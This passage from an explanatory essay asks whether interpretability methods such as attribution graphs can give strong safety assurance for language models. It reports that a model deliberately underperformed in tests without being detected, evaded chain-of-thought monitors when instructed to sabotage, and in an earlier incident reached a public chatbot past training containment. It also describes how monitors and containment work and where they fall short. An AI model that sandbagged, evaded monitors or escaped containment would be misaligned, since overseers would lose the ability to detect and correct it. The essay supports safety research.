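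Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, but a rough one. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token on only 50% of test prompts (the team left out prompts that the original got wrong or was very sure about). To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add whatever corrections the transcoder needs on that prompt and copy the original's attention patterns. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the influence of one internal feature on another becomes a simple product:

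influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The sum of the influences arriving at a feature determines how active it is. An attribution graph maps these influences from the prompt to the output. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

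The graph covers only one prompt because the corrections and attention patterns are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

One of the graphs explains why Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also includes a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. To check that the original model works this way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features instead, and it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence about how Haiku completes this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain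 contexts, and say the examples can't guarantee that it operates in others.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they are not a random sample of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method has been tested more widely. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated and extended the work, and Neuronpedia has published their results.

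Many of the failures involve attention. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, it answers B. The graph shows that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces attention from a single run of the model, without a replacement model. Both methods make explanations of individual prompts more complete, but each explanation still covers only one prompt.

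### Why a graph for all prompts is harder

The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could read a general algorithm from them. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found most of the connections difficult to understand.

One reason is interference. Millions of internal features write to and read from the same channel, so almost every pair has some connection, including strong connections between features that are never active together on normal text. The team filters these out by multiplying each weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

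V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features and E is the average over a dataset. The filtered connections make much more sense, but they now describe how the model behaves on that dataset instead of on every input. A connection that matters only during an unusual attack gets a value of zero if the dataset contains no such attack.

The filter also handles suppression badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection disappears from the results. Such connections can matter for safety, because engineers need to see them to know what can turn off a safeguard. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer.

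The other reason is that much of the influence between features passes through attention layers, and where those layers send it depends on the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success on a small domain, the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one path and works out along another that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The active features were connected in the same general pattern across the domain. The researchers could run every prompt and record exactly when each feature was active, which is impossible for ordinary language.

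### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is far easier to read than an attribution graph, but the model may write down reasons it didn't use or leave out reasons it did. If Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, as taught in schools, its answer would be right but its explanation would not match the graph. A lender that searches the written reasoning for mentions of an applicant's age therefore still has to rerun the model with other ages to check whether age affects the decision.

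Developers use chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour, which doesn't require a complete and accurate explanation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its reasoning. Such a statement gives a developer good reason to step in, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the model isn't cheating.

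This evidence has recently weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It escaped detection when it deliberately underperformed in tests, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

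OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. One successful evasion still disproves the claim that the monitors always catch sabotage, but it doesn't show how often Astra would try to evade them without being told to.

OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference is plausible as long as models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, but some new architectures might remove that need. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, had alarmed safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique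 further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds, and that the criteria for crossing the first one focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Ruling out an action by listing every internal feature

A more ambitious approach would use interpretability to support universal claims. A language model has far fewer internal features than possible inputs. If researchers could list all the features and show that no combination of them produces the forbidden action, they would have shown that no input can produce it, without checking each input.

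This works for the pump. The network version of controller B has only two internal units, and neither can be active unless the dose is within the limit, so the safety claim is true. In controller A, the override unit does not depend on the dose, and an engineer who examines that unit will find the fault.

The argument needs three premises: the list is complete, the labels are right, and the researchers have accounted for combinations.

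If the engineer's list for controller A left out the override unit, A would look safe. Ameisen and colleagues call the parts of a model's computation that their transcoders miss "dark matter". Their largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the gaps may be worst where a safety claim most needs coverage. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, but almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was unexplained error, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

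A feature's absence from the list is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line, but found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

Supporters can point to measurements showing that larger transcoders leave less unexplained. They can also use compact proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, which don't require a complete list, provided that little is missing. But low error on ordinary text doesn't show that little is missing on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the model and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

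Labels can mislead too. Suppose staff have only used the override with a safe dose. An engineer who labels controller A's override unit from past records might call it "override with a safe dose", and A would then look like B. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake with addition. Based on examples in text, they thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a final 6 and a final 9. They could correct the label because they knew how the feature behaved on all 10,000 sums. They expect labelling to be much harder for features involved in refusals, which come in many fine gradations.

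A concept may not have a single feature to label. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower ones. Someone looking for a feature that represents deceiving the user might likewise find dozens of partial ones, and would have to decide whether they together cover the whole concept. Ameisen and colleagues suggest transcoders that represent concepts at several levels of detail, and automated labelling that is better than people's. An exact definition would be safer than any label, but a feature deep in a language model depends on many layers of earlier features, so defining it in terms of the input text means analysing much of the network.

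Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features does not show what the features do in combination. Suppose a version of controller A has one unit for the override and another for the maintenance code, and each provides half of what is needed to release the drug. Only the two units together can release it. With 30 million features there are about 450 trillion pairs, and if any 235 features could be active at once, there would be about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sets at a single token.

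If the features' effects simply add up, researchers don't have to check each of these sets. They can add the largest contribution each feature can make to the forbidden output and show that the total stays below the level that triggers it. But this total may be far above that level. Suppose each of the 30 million features can add at most 0.001 to a score, and the model acts when the score reaches 10. Then 235 active features add at most 0.235, but all 30 million together could add 30,000. To use the lower figure, researchers would have to prove that only a few features are ever active at once. The 235 is an average over a dataset, so it can't serve as that proof. In a real transformer, the effects also pass through later layers, where they don't simply add up.

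### What OpenAI claims about its models

Developers tend to publish conclusions that are weaker than universal claims. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, whose argument OpenAI describes as "about risk". OpenAI calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The standard for safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is "acceptably safe", which a system can meet even if it could still take a forbidden action.

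OpenAI's guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. They recommend, for instance, withholding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, because a model whose written reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide its real reasons.

Containment comes closest to a universal claim. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, which amounts to claiming that no action during training reaches the internet. The barrier is meant to hold whatever the model does. OpenAI tests it by having its strongest models try to break out, but failed attempts don't rule out routes the models didn't try. InfoCom describes an earlier incident in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. That single incident showed that the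 barriers in place at the time had a gap.

Claims about the models' own behaviour are mostly comparative. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This supports a claim about how often Astra misbehaves on similar tasks, but other tasks may reveal new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long-running work, they found failures that existing evaluations had not captured. In November, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and that it judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient.

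Evidence from inside the model mainly helps with monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, but a harmful action may already have taken effect by then.

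Outside assessors are now examining some more specific claims. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
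- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use covers every entry in a finite record, so assessors could in principle check them all, provided they can recognise subversion. The claim about detectable reasoning is much harder to support because it also covers cases that haven't happened. Astra's evasions under instruction already count against a version of that claim that relies only on chains of thought. Goodfire, another of the four organisations, will use interpretability mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

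### Whether interpretability could provide strong assurance

Researchers who expect more from interpretability can point to rapid progress. The first attribution graphs couldn't explain attention, but a partial fix followed within months. Larger transcoders reproduce the original model more accurately, and their features are easier to interpret by Ameisen and colleagues' measures. The team expects further advances to make more of a model's behaviour readable, whether through gradual improvement or a completely different way of dividing a model into parts. Experimenters also have unusual access to their subject, since they can read and change any number inside a model and run it again.

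If models become better at leaving incriminating reasons out of what they write, developers will need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. OpenAI says the Astra results show the importance of auditing methods that don't rely only on the chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method can sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that isn't clear from a model's responses.

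Those who doubt that this progress will lead to strong assurance can accept all of it. They object that it consists of better averages on ordinary text, while a universal claim depends on the worst input. Larger transcoders also have drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became more specific as the transcoder grew, which makes it harder to search for one dangerous concept. When they changed features in both the replacement model and the original, the effects agreed fairly well one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. A transcoder that reproduces a model's activity more accurately may therefore be a worse guide to how the model produces that activity.

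The doubters currently have the stronger case on universal claims, because nobody has met any of the three premises for a commercial language model. But they could turn out to be wrong even if nobody produces a complete list of features. The disagreement is largely about whether the unexplained part of a large model can ever become small enough for a compact proof to guarantee anything useful.
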